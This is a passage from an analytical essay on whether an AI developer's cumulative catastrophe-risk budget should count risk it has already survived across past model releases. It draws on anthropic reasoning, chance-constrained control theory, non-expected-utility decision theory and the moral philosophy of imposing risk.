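For extinction itself, the argument relies on an example with supervolcanoes. Each period has a 50% chance of an eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The chance of an eruption that humanity survives is 5%, so the chance of surviving a period is 55% (the 50% chance of no eruption plus the 5%). Among the periods that humanity survives, one in eleven (5/55) has an eruption. The true eruption rate is therefore 5.5 times the rate that survivors would typically find in the geological record.

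Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but denies that survivors should multiply their observed rate by 5.5. The calculation assumes a known eruption rate, but survivors have to infer the rate from their record. Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods. That history is about 72 times more probable if the rate is one in eleven than if it is one in two. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption is a factor in both probabilities, so it cancels.

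Surviving for a long time is evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare. But given that survival, any eruptions on record are evidence that the true rate is higher than the observed one. Thomas argues that earlier authors focused on the second effect and neglected the first. With a long enough record, the two effects cancel, and survivors should believe that the true rate is close to the observed one.

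He illustrates the point with a human, Jack, and a Martian, Jill, who both know the whole history of eruptions on Earth. An eruption on Earth could never have prevented Jill from existing, so anthropic shadow does not affect her estimate, and she can use the record in the ordinary way. Jack has the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes. So if Jill should conclude that eruptions are rare, Jack should too.

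The argument for the shadow draws support from cases where selection does spoil the evidence. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But Thomas adds that if the net's makers designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. The conclusion depends on what all the evidence, including the facts about the net, makes probable, not on whether the person could have caught a small fish.

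Selection can still mislead people who study AI developers. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. That is no evidence for the diet, because he chose people who had survived. It would be good evidence if he had chosen them at random when they were young and all had reached a hundred. Likewise, a developer's clean record is weaker evidence of safety if someone picked that developer from many because of its record than if they chose it before its first release.

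Thomas's reply depends on the contested premise that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. On a rival approach, people first imagine not knowing which person they are and then update when they learn it, which can favour hypotheses with fewer people. Thomas expects disagreement, but thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about chances had to wait for a theory of such strange situations.

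Forum discussion has tended to support his conclusion with other arguments. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* concludes that there is no anthropic shadow under either of the two best-known rules for reasoning about one's own existence, even if there is only one world. The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were a random member of all observers, while the self-indication assumption treats existing at all as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette. A player who survives can conclude that they probably picked up the safer gun, although they could never have observed their own death. If one gun fires 2% of the time, the other fires 20% of the time and the player chose at random, five survivals leave a 26.6% chance that they hold the more dangerous gun. The developer's estimate for the sixth release therefore falls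 to 6.8%, even if the catastrophe is extinction.

### Near misses

The volcano example includes evidence from a past event, which the developer's calculation left out. People who survived an eruption know that it happened and can learn more from it than from an uneventful century. A developer can look for similar events in its own record, such as a dangerous failure that stopped short of catastrophe by luck.

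Suppose a near miss is always twice as likely as a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe per release is 2%, each release has a 4% chance of a near miss and a 94% chance of passing without incident. If the risk is 20%, the chances are 40% and 40%. The developer again starts with equal odds on the two risk levels and makes five releases without a catastrophe. Its risk estimate for the sixth release then depends on how many near misses it found. If it looked carefully and found none, the estimate falls from 11% to 2.2%. With one near miss, it falls to 6.4%, and with two, it rises to 17.9%.

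People seem to mistake lucky escapes for good management. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. They gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure.

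In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also affect people's choices. In one experiment, they gave every participant data on failures and then gave one group an extra paragraph about a near miss. That group chose the riskier option more often because the situation felt safer to them.

That could have been a sensible response, since survival can be evidence of safety. The researchers considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested a different one. Participants felt less at risk after a near miss, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. They therefore lacked the justification of a developer that follows Bayes' theorem, which takes more risk only because its estimate has fallen and can show by how much. The studies were controlled and used hypothetical projects, so they can't show how often AI companies make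 the same mistake. Some participants were NASA staff, however, which makes it harder to attribute the result to inexperience.

Related research found a similar pattern with natural hazards. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action if they had experienced a near miss involving flooding or a possible hurricane. A later paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012, highlighted in Schneier's 2015 *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*), adds that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret the near miss as a disaster that did not occur. It also sets out to explain why some near misses lead to action instead of complacency. So the error isn't inevitable, and it may depend on how an organisation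 describes its near misses.

An organisation also has to find out about its near misses before it can learn from them. LawAI argues that the European Union should clarify whether AI companies must report near misses, and that they should have to when one shows a material increase in the risk from a model. It recommends a similar duty in California. Without such reports, a regulator that sees only past releases without disaster might put the risk of disaster from the next release at 6.8% when the full record would justify 17.9%.

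### Changed stakes

Past releases can also change how much the future is worth, how much the next model adds and how much risk it carries. A planner who raises the value of the future as releases succeed already accounts for the first of these. The gain from a new model may shrink at the same time. If the fifth model does most of what the sixth can do, the developer should count only the sixth's improvement over the fifth as a gain.

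Damage from earlier releases can make the next one riskier. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, which build up gradually. A release might cause no disaster but leave institutions weaker or people more dependent on systems they can't check. Suppose the first release does this and raises the risk of every later one from 2% to 2.5%. A gain of 2.5 then no longer justifies the sixth release, and the developer can conclude this without a ledger of past risk.

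A good planner would have included the first release's effect on later risk when deciding whether to make it. If the planner expected to make five more releases, raising their risk from 2% to 2.5% each would lower the chance of surviving them all from 90.4% to 88.1%. Combined with the first release's own 2% risk, this is equivalent to a 4.5% risk from that release. A ledger that records 4.5% for the first release and then 2.5% for each later one counts the extra half a percentage point on each later release twice.

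Risk left by an earlier release can also make the next release look better. Suppose an earlier model has already spread knowledge that gives someone a 1.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the developer does next, and releasing the sixth model would raise the chance to 2%. The marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds, is about half a percentage point, so the gain needed to justify it falls from 2.04 to 0.51. The lower threshold is right for the current decision, because holding the model back would prevent only the added risk. The developer should have counted the 1.5% against the earlier model, before the knowledge spread.

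## Does a limit on total probability require counting past risk?

If every release adds a gain of 2.5, the plan with the highest expected value has nine releases and a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. But a developer that takes its 10% budget literally wants the most benefit it can get from a plan whose total chance of catastrophe is no more than 10%. Mathematicians call such a limit a chance constraint.

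Engineers use chance constraints to plan under uncertainty. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle driving among obstacles. A stage-wise constraint limits the chance of a collision at each moment, while a mission-wide constraint limits the chance of any collision during the whole drive. Wang and Gros consider the mission-wide constraint arguably more meaningful because it directly addresses the risk of running the mission.

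The 10% budget limits cumulative risk across the whole mission, including every past and future release. Anyone who adopts this limit has therefore already decided that survived risk counts as spent. The mathematics can still show how much of the budget is left, and what goes wrong if the developer keeps the limit but ignores past risk.

### What remains after survival

Let B be the budget, C the cumulative risk the developer has run and x the risk it has still to run. The series ends safely only if the developer survives both parts, so the total chance of safety is (1 − C)(1 − x). This has to be at least 1 − B, which gives

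x ≤ (B − C)/(1 − C).

After five releases of 2%, this is (10 − 9.61)/90.39, the familiar 0.43%, while simple subtraction leaves nothing.

To see why the answers differ, suppose 10,000 developers follow the same plan. A 10% budget allows 1,000 of them to cause a catastrophe. The first release causes 200 catastrophes, but the second causes only 196, because just 9,800 developers are left to make it. After the fifth release the total is 961, which allows 39 more catastrophes among the 9,039 remaining developers, or 0.43%. The gap is much wider when the risks are large. With a 50% budget and five releases of 10%, subtraction again leaves nothing, while the formula leaves 15.3%.

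Wang and Gros prove a general version of this by splitting a mission's safety into the safety so far and the safety to come. If a plan meets the cap at the start, its chance of finishing safely never drops below the promised level when averaged over all possible histories, with failed ones counted as zero. Before the first release, a developer that plans to use its whole budget has a 90% chance of finishing safely. After five safe releases, its chance must be 99.6%, because the average over all histories, including the 9.6% that have failed by then, must still be 90%.

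### A fresh cap after every five releases

Suppose the developer plans again after five safe releases and applies a new 10% cap to future releases. It can then make five more. If it does this after every five releases, each plan satisfies the cap when the developer makes it, but the total risk across all the plans keeps rising.

| Rounds of planning | Releases | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.6% |
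| 2 | 10 | 18.3% |
| 3 | 15 | 26.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 33.2% |
| 7 | 35 | 50.7% |

Replanning can be compatible with a limit on total probability. An autonomous vehicle may recalculate its route at every moment because its position never exactly matches its prediction. Wang and Gros allow this if each new plan keeps at least a set fraction of the probability of staying safe that the old plan would have had from the same position. The overall guarantee is the original one multiplied by all these fractions. If every fraction is 1, the guarantee is unchanged. If each of ten revisions keeps only 99%, a 90% guarantee becomes 81.4%. The planner can always meet the condition by continuing with the old plan.

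A fresh cap reduces safety much more. The developer's old plan was to stop after five releases, which would have made safety certain from then on. Under the new plan, the chance of safety is only 90.4%, and the next round reduces it by the same proportion.

### The ledger as part of the state

In *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) explain why a sensible planner with a fixed limit ends up breaking it. Their explanation depends on what the planner knows when it decides. They call a series of planning problems consistent over time if the plan that is best at the start is still best whenever the planner solves the problem again.

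Without a constraint, a planner can base its decisions on the state alone, which is the least information about its situation that it needs to choose well. The probability of having reached that state cancels, so survived risk is sunk for such a planner.

A limit on a probability is an exception because the probability covers situations the planner is no longer in. After five safe releases, the developer observes that no catastrophe has happened, just as it did before the first release. If its decisions depend only on that observation, it will apply the whole 10% limit again. Carpentier and colleagues call keeping the same limit for each later problem a "naive" way to model the situation.

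The planner's decisions become consistent again if they also depend on the probabilities, calculated at the start, of all the situations it could have been in by now. For the developer, these are 90.39% for no catastrophe and 9.61% for catastrophe. Because they add up to 100%, the developer needs to record only one, as the cumulative ledger does. In most problems the full set of probabilities is far too detailed to use, and Carpentier and colleagues call their general solution intractable in practice. A series of releases with known risks is an easy case because a catastrophe ends the series and there is only one way to survive.

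Their result shows that a planner with a limit on total probability and no record of the past will later choose things that its original plan ruled out. It doesn't show that anyone should limit the total.

For the same reason, the ledger should keep the developer's original risk estimate even when experience changes its beliefs. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019), on planning for robots that are unsure of their surroundings, defines a plan's risk as one minus the expected product of the chances of surviving each step, with the expectation taken at the start. If a developer initially thought its models equally likely to carry a 2% or a 20% risk per release, five releases would have a total risk of 38.4%. Under a 40% limit, a developer that survived them could take at most a further 2.6% risk, so it could not make a sixth release at 6.8%. If it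 recalculated the past releases using its new beliefs, they would count for only 24.9%. That would leave room for a further 20% and allow the sixth release, even though the total risk estimated at the start would then exceed the promised 40%.

This also weakens the Egyptology objection. Under a strict chance constraint, the ledger total stays at 9.6% even if auditors discover that the third release carried a risk of 8%, provided that the original 2% estimate was an honest average over the developer's uncertainty.

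### Haviv's example

In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv (1996) showed that a limit on an expected total can rule out an option that looks acceptable once the planner reaches it. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) retell his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. A process is equally likely to go to either of two places. The first is a loop that pays nothing and is in bad states 20% of the time. At the second, a planner chooses between a loop that pays $10 a step and one that pays $20 a step but is in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

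Judged from the start, the $20 loop breaks the 12.5% limit, because half of 20% plus half of 10% is 15%. The planner therefore has to choose the $10 loop. But someone who began at the point of choice would take the $20 loop, because its risk from there is only 10%. Haviv regretted that this violates Bellman's principle, which holds that the rest of a best plan is also the best plan from the point the planner has reached.

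Chong and colleagues reply that the principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. They prove that the original plan is still best at the point of choice under a tighter limit of 5%, and describe the other 7.5 percentage points as "spent". The remaining-budget formula has the same structure. It subtracts 10% (a 50% chance of a 20% loop) from the 12.5% limit, then divides the remaining 2.5% by the 50% chance of reaching the choice, which gives 5%.

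Chong and colleagues suspect that this wouldn't satisfy Haviv. When choosing, a planner knows that the process will never enter the bad loop, so it seems odd for that loop to restrict what the planner may do. The same complaint applies to the developer, which knows after five releases that none of them caused a catastrophe. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to things the decision-maker controls. Nobody chose the bad loop in Haviv's example, whereas the developer chose its first five releases. The principle therefore counts most clearly against including accidents or other companies' risks in a developer's total. How it applies to the developer's own past depends on when one asks, because the developer controlled all six releases at the start but controls only the sixth now.

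Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to each history separately, which restores Bellman's principle. This works for a process that repeatedly visits bad states, because the limit can apply to the share of time each history spends in them. But a catastrophe that ends the series either happens in a given history or doesn't, so a 10% limit on each history would forbid any risk at all.

A limit on total probability can also become too loose. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) give the example of a person who has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and wants to keep the chance of bankruptcy below 30%.

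| Lottery | Choice | Satisfaction | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win | Save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 20% |

By the paper's own figures, squandering after a win and saving after a loss is better than saving in both cases, which the paper gives as the best plan. It has an expected satisfaction of 14 rather than 12, and its 28% chance of bankruptcy is within the limit. It also makes bankruptcy certain for anyone who wins. The limit permits this because a win is so unlikely that bankruptcy after one adds only 10 percentage points to the total chance of bankruptcy.

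A developer's budget has the same weakness. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of taking the lead. A developer that plans a release certain to cause a catastrophe if that happens, and no risky releases otherwise, would meet a 10% cap exactly.

### Limits at every stage

Some researchers have tried to remove the conflict between earlier and later judgments by changing how planners measure risk. A measure is time-consistent if, whenever two plans are the same up to some later point and one looks less risky in every situation that could arise there, that plan also looks less risky now. Variance is not time-consistent. Chow and Pavone describe a planner with a strict limit on the variance of its total costs. If it happens to incur no cost at the first stage, it deliberately incurs a cost of 20 instead of 10 at the second, so that the total is 20 however the first stage turns out.

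Time-consistent risk measures compound the risk of one step with the risk of the next. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, use measures that depend only on the present state and the future, so a planner can calculate the risk ahead without knowing the history. How much risk the planner may still take does depend on the past, so their method adds the remaining allowance to the state and updates it at every step.

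In their other paper, the planner measures risk differently but still keeps a running allowance. The new allowance equals the old one plus any change in the risk ahead. A developer that starts with a 10% allowance and plans five releases has 9.61% risk ahead at first and none after the fifth release, so 0.39% of the allowance is left. This is slightly stricter than 0.43%, because the rule reserves the same unused margin for histories that have already ended in catastrophe, where it is of no use.

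Only a separate limit on each stage, such as a reset rule of 2% per release, avoids counting past risk. Such a limit never conflicts with an earlier plan, but it doesn't by itself limit the total. To keep the total within a limit using stage-wise limits, Wang and Gros divide the allowed risk by the number of stages. A total limit of 10% over fifty releases then allows 0.2% for each release.

To get that guarantee, the developer needs to know in advance how many releases there will be, and it loses any allowance it doesn't use. It could never make a release with a 2% risk, even if that were its only risky release. The division also ignores any connection between failures. If the fifty models were either all dangerous or all safe, the total risk would be far below 10%, and the limit on each release would be needlessly strict. With a ledger, the developer can divide the risk among releases however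 it likes and stop when the budget runs out.

### Why limit the total?

Whether a concern about total probability requires counting past risk depends on how total risk is penalized. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, replace the hard limit with a penalty that depends on the mission's total chance of safety. If the penalty is linear, so that each extra percentage point of risk adds the same amount, the planner can work from the present state alone. They add that this may be true only of linear penalties. A hard cap of 10% imposes no penalty up to 10% and an infinite one beyond it, so the planner has to know how close it already is to the cap.

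The premise to test is therefore that the eleventh percentage point of risk is infinitely worse than the tenth. That is hard to defend by the harm alone, since five safe releases would not make a catastrophe caused by the sixth any worse.

A forward-looking planner can stop at the same point as a capped developer without keeping track of past risk. Suppose the planner counts a catastrophe as 11 units worse than losing the whole future. If the starting value is 100 and each release brings a gain of 2.5 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, the planner stops after five releases, as the capped developer does. The two differ if a sixth model has an unexpected gain of 10. The planner releases it, because the expected value is 119.8, against 112.5 for stopping. The capped developer would refuse to release it whatever the gain.

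Engineers have a practical reason to prefer caps. Wang and Gros note that it's hard to choose the right penalty, since one that is too high makes plans overcautious and one that is too low makes them dangerous. They add that regulations may require a limit over a whole mission. People who can't agree on how bad a permanent loss of human control would be might still agree to keep its probability below 10%. But then the cap is a substitute for a penalty that nobody can agree on, and a large unexpected gain is a reason to reconsider it.

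Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, reject a fixed cap for a similar reason. They imagine an underwater vehicle collecting samples in Europa's oceans. With a low cap, the vehicle stays away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples are beside them, but with a high cap it goes close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. They propose a cap that rises with the expected reward, but by less and less. Past risk still counts under this rule because the limit applies to the whole plan from the start, but a big enough gain can raise the limit. Keeping the limit at exactly 10% whatever the gain requires a reason from outside the calculation, such as a promise to other people or doubts about one's own self-control.

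### When information looks harmful

Planners who maximise expected utility can never expect to lose by learning something for free, since they can always ignore it. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which a chance constraint seems to break this rule. The expected value of partial information was negative, and the value of perfect information was lower still.

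The developer's case can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has an 8% risk of causing a catastrophe, releasing it brings a benefit of 20, and the developer's calculation counts only this benefit, relying on the 10% cap to limit the risk of catastrophe. A partial test would flag one model in twenty as having a 12% risk. A perfect test would identify every model that would cause a catastrophe. The developer reapplies the cap after each test result.

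| Test | Chance of release | Expected benefit | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0 | 8.0% |
| Partial | 95% | 19.0 | 7.4% |
| Perfect | 92% | 18.4 | 0% |

The perfect test prevents every catastrophe, yet by this accounting it is the worst option. The cap puts no penalty on risk below 10%, so the developer gets no credit for removing that risk and counts only the releases it gave up.

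Blau's paper started a long argument. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) was sceptical, and distinguished negative values of information from the odd result that perfect information is worth less than partial information. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) was much harsher. It found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the approach "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Its preferred comparison was stochastic programming with recourse, which puts a cost on failures and later corrections. Nobody can correct a catastrophe of the kind considered here, but a planner can still put a cost on it. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* (1987), by Nau, used a numerical example to show that the value of information was still difficult to explain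 within chance-constrained programming.

Applying the cap once, to the whole plan, removes the negative values in the developer's example, because the developer can then ignore the test and release every model at a total risk of 8%. Taken literally, though, this lets it release a model that the perfect test has just shown to be catastrophic. The developer avoids that only if it also counts the catastrophe as a loss. If the future is worth 100 and a catastrophe destroys it, releasing without a test has an expected value of 110.4. The perfect test raises this to 118.4, because the developer holds back the 8% of models that would have caused a catastrophe.

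## Can it be rational to give weight to risk already borne?

One possible reason to keep a strict cap on total risk, regardless of what a release would gain, is that risk matters in itself, even after it has passed. Several decision theorists hold that a rational agent with perfect self-control may let the risks it has already borne affect its next choice. Some moral philosophers go further, holding that exposing people to a risk harms or wrongs them even if nothing happens.

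### Borne, but not irrelevant

Economists call separability the independence axiom when they state it in terms of probabilities, and many people's choices violate it. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. An expected utility maximiser cannot have both preferences.

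Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells a version by Howard Raiffa that turns these choices into a sequence. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Anyone who draws an orange ball gets a fixed prize. Anyone who draws a white one chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the fixed prize is $1 million, the two possible plans match Allais's first pair of options, and if it is nothing, they match his second pair. People with Allais's preferences therefore plan to take the certain million in the first version and the gamble in the second. But once they have drawn a white ball, they can no longer get the orange prize, and both versions leave them with the same choice. If they consider only the outcomes still possible, they will choose the same way in both and break one of their plans.

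In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina (1989) rejected the assumption that people with non-expected utility preferences should look only ahead. For them, he wrote, a risk that was borne but did not materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. After drawing a white ball, such a person still compares the complete gambles they faced at the start, including the 89% chance that has now passed. They still prefer their original plan, so they carry it out.

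*Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) retells Machina's most famous example, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them directly. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail gets the treat, and Benjamin asks for another toss. If the mother considered only the future, she would have to agree, since she still prefers tossing a coin to handing the treat over. After a second toss she would have to agree to a third. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

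A developer that followed Machina would likewise decide on its sixth release by comparing a 90.4% chance of the present future with an 88.6% chance of a better one, as it could have done before the first release. It would not treat the present future as certain and the better one as 98% likely.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, accepted much of Machina's case but doubted that the mother's example shows much about rational choice under uncertainty. They thought that it depended on fairness and on a prize that she can't divide. They also proposed that a risk that didn't materialise should change someone's behaviour only if it changed their options. On this view, five safe releases would give the developer no reason to choose differently if they left it with the same future and the same sort of model to release.

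Edward McClennen defended a related approach, resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and treats that judgment as settling what to do later. Lotito considers this substantially equivalent to Machina's approach, but Etchart-Vincent points out that Machina's agent still prefers the plan when the time comes, while McClennen's may have to act against a later preference.

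### Past risk can count in either direction

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory (2013) lets us calculate how much difference past risk makes. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* explains the method. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement in utility multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) is simply p, the result is expected utility. Buchak often uses p² for a cautious agent. Such an agent would refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, because the gamble's value is −100 + 0.5² × 300, or −25, although the average result is a gain of $50.

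The developer values a catastrophe at 0, the future as it now stands at 100, and a successful sixth release at 100 + g. If it decides afresh after five releases, it compares r(0.98) × (100 + g) for releasing with 100 for holding back. If it judges from the start, with the first five releases the same in both plans, it compares r(0.886) × (100 + g) with r(0.904) × 100. The table shows how large g must be to justify the sixth release under four versions of the weighting function r.

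| Weight given to a chance p | Gain needed, deciding afresh | Gain needed, judging from the start |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| p² | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| 0.95p, or 1 if certain | 7.41 | 2.04 |
| 5p − 4, or 0 if p is below 80% | 11.1 | 21.1 |

In the second row, past risk makes no difference, even though this developer violates the independence axiom. Squaring 0.904 × 0.98 gives the same result as squaring each number and then multiplying, so the factor for past risk cancels, as it does under expected utility. The developer treats every 2% risk as if it were 3.96%.

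In the fourth row, past risk counts against the next release, as it would on a ledger. Suppose the sixth model has a gain of 15. A developer deciding afresh values releasing it at 103.5 and holding it back at 100, so it releases the model. Judged from the start, a plan that includes the sixth release is worth 49.4 and one that stops after five is worth 52.0. A developer that follows Machina or McClennen therefore holds the model back, because it values chances of survival near 80% so little that each further drop in them is serious.

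The third row shows the opposite effect. This developer values certainty highly, so any chance short of certainty counts for 5% less. If the sixth model has a gain of 5, the developer would hold it back when deciding afresh, because releasing is worth 97.8 and holding back is worth 100. Viewed from the start, though, both plans were uncertain, so the 5% reduction applies to both, and the plan with six releases is worth 88.4 while the plan with five is worth 85.9. Counting the past risk makes this developer release a model that it would otherwise have withheld.

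Allais's examples, which motivate much of this theory, fit the third row better than the fourth. People plan to take the gamble if any ball other than white would leave them with nothing, although many would take the certain million if offered the choice directly. A developer with similar preferences would treat a 9.6% risk already run as a reason to accept more risk. Machina's claim that borne risk is relevant therefore does not establish that it is spent, which also requires preferences of a particular shape.

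*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* raises a different problem for theories like Buchak's. An agent that refuses one of the $200 bets would value a hundred of them at $4,004.56, because its wins and losses would almost certainly average out to a profit. A resolute agent that considers all its life's gambles together will therefore treat each small one almost as an expected utility maximiser would. That reasoning doesn't extend to catastrophic releases, because no later success makes up for a catastrophe that ends the series. Under the squared weights, the developer still treats a 2% risk as 3.96% however many releases it plans.

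### Does the agent end up worse off?

The main objection to such preferences is that they lead agents to harm their own interests. In the fourth row, the developer knows before its first release that, if it decides afresh each time, it will make the sixth release. It would prefer a plan that leaves out the sixth, and would give up about 5 of the 100 units of future value to make that release impossible. If someone offers to do this for 2 units, the developer accepts, and if it then survives the first five releases, its future is worth 98. It could have had 100 by declining the offer and holding the sixth model back. Accepting is therefore worse than declining and holding back whenever the developer survives those five releases, and never better.

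Philosophers make similar arguments with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it where it started with less money. Gustafsson (2022) claims that such arguments can support every axiom of expected utility theory. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* also lists R. A. Briggs's 2015 paper on the costs of abandoning the sure-thing principle as tentative support for the charge. Briggs, like the others, considers whether violating that principle leads to excessive losses in sequences of choices.

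*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* nevertheless rejects the charge, and its answer depends on what counts as doing badly by one's own standards. Suppose first that the agent's attitudes to gambles are among its basic aims, which are beyond criticism. Then the developer has done nothing irrational, because at each point it chose the gamble it most wanted. But this defence protects almost any preference. Someone who liked predictable results enough could rationally choose an option that turns out worse whatever happens.

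Suppose instead that only outcomes matter and attitudes to gambles are just ways of pursuing them. Then the developer that pays 2 has made a real mistake. But this view also leaves a lot of freedom about which gambles it is rational to take. The paper's example is a Cookie Monster who cares only about how many cookies it eats and must decide whether to give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100. Either choice seems reasonable. If so, the developer is free to refuse the sixth release when the time comes, even if it would then prefer to go ahead. It can therefore avoid the loss without becoming an expected utility maximiser.

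The reply shows that the loss doesn't force the developer to adopt expected utility theory, but it gives the ledger only limited support, because the developer can also avoid the loss by refusing to pay and then making the sixth release. On this account, it is rational either to give weight to the earlier risk or to ignore it.

McClennen's positive argument for honouring the plan is that the agent's earlier and later selves can both gain from it. In the example, a developer that trusts itself to hold back doesn't pay the 2, so its later self has a future worth 100 instead of 98. The argument is weaker if nobody offers a way to rule out the sixth release, because the later self then has no fee to save and, by its own valuation, gives up 3.5 by holding back.

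Planning backwards from the last decision also avoids the conflict, but it limits how far an agent can depart from expected utility theory. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) finds that rank-dependent models, which include Buchak's, allow a departure in at most one stage of a decision tree if the agent works backwards and uses the same kind of model throughout. A developer with six risky decisions could then be especially cautious about only one of them.

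Etchart-Vincent questions how serious the threat of exploitation is in practice, since people who notice that someone is draining their money can stop trading. She also reports that the few available experiments count against Machina's view, because participants tended to abandon their earlier plans and decide based on what lay ahead. These results describe how people behave, but they don't settle whether an agent who stuck to its plans would be irrational.

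### Caring about how chances are shared

The mother's refusal to toss again seems right even to people with no opinion about Allais's lotteries. Bradley and Stefánsson explain why in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, and their explanation distinguishes her case from the developer's.

They propose that people can value chances for their own sake, and that extra chance is worth less the more of it someone already has. A half chance of the treat is then worth more than half as much as the treat, so giving each child a half chance is better than giving one child a certainty. The child who loses the toss still had something of value. If the mother ignored the result, she would take that value away from the winner, so the past toss gives her a reason to stick to it. If she tossed again whenever the first toss landed heads, Benjamin would get the treat on a first toss of tails, or on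 heads followed by tails. His overall chance would be 3/4, leaving Abigail with 1/4.

A sixth release changes an overall chance in a similar way. If the public had a 90.4% chance of coming through the developer's five planned releases safely, an unplanned sixth reduces that chance, measured from the start, to 88.6%. Someone who valued the original chance for its own sake could object that the developer has retroactively reduced it. This is probably the closest the theory comes to a direct argument for a ledger.

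The comparison breaks down over fairness. Abigail and Benjamin have competing claims to one treat, and another toss would favour one over the other. If a catastrophe would affect everyone, nobody loses out to a rival when the total chance of safety falls. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention another possible explanation for the mother's refusal, which is that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won. The earlier odds would then matter only because they led to Abigail's present right to the treat.

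Bradley and Stefánsson reach a different verdict on people who are simply averse to risk. Someone who wants to eliminate risk can do so now, whatever risks they ran before and even if those turned out well. Such a person should foresee what they will want once the uncertainty is gone and plan accordingly. A developer that holds back only because it dislikes risk should therefore ignore the risks it has survived, contrary to Machina. For Bradley and Stefánsson, past chances still matter when the concern is how people shared them.

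This concern would apply to releases that put some people at more risk than others. Suppose a developer tests each new model in one region first, with a 2% risk of a catastrophe that would stay in that region. After five releases tested in region A, people there have borne a cumulative risk of 9.6% and people in region B none. A sixth test carries the same 2% risk in either region. A regulator that considers only future risk has no reason to prefer either one, but a regulator that also cares about sharing risk fairly has a reason to choose B. That reason affects where the test should take place, but not whether the total risk has grown too large.

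Bradley and Stefánsson's argument is also difficult to apply here because it concerns objective chances, such as those of a fair coin, and excludes an agent's mere degree of belief. The 2% risk that a developer assigns to a release is mostly a judgment. If the developer later decides that the figure should have been 0.2%, it is hard to say that the public ever bore the larger risk in the sense the argument requires.

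### Was the exposure itself a harm?

The moral case for counting survived risk doesn't need an unusual theory of rational choice. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein has argued that exposing people to a risk of harm is itself a harm to them, whether or not the feared event happens. John Oberdiek puts more weight on autonomy, arguing that imposing a risk on people takes away safe options. Critics answer that a risk that never materialises can leave a person's life exactly as it would have been, especially if they never knew about it, and find it hard to say what that person has lost.

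If Finkelstein or Oberdiek is right, the first five releases did some harm even though all of them went well, but it doesn't follow that this harm should count against the sixth. Suppose that exposing the public to a 2% risk is itself as bad as losing 0.5 units, on top of the possible catastrophe. The gain needed to justify a release then rises from 2.04 to 2.55. The increase is the same for every release, because each exposes people to a new 2% risk. The harm of the earlier exposures is the same whether or not the developer releases the sixth model, so it doesn't affect that decision. A forward-looking developer should count the harm of the new exposure when deciding on the next release, and can do this without a running total.

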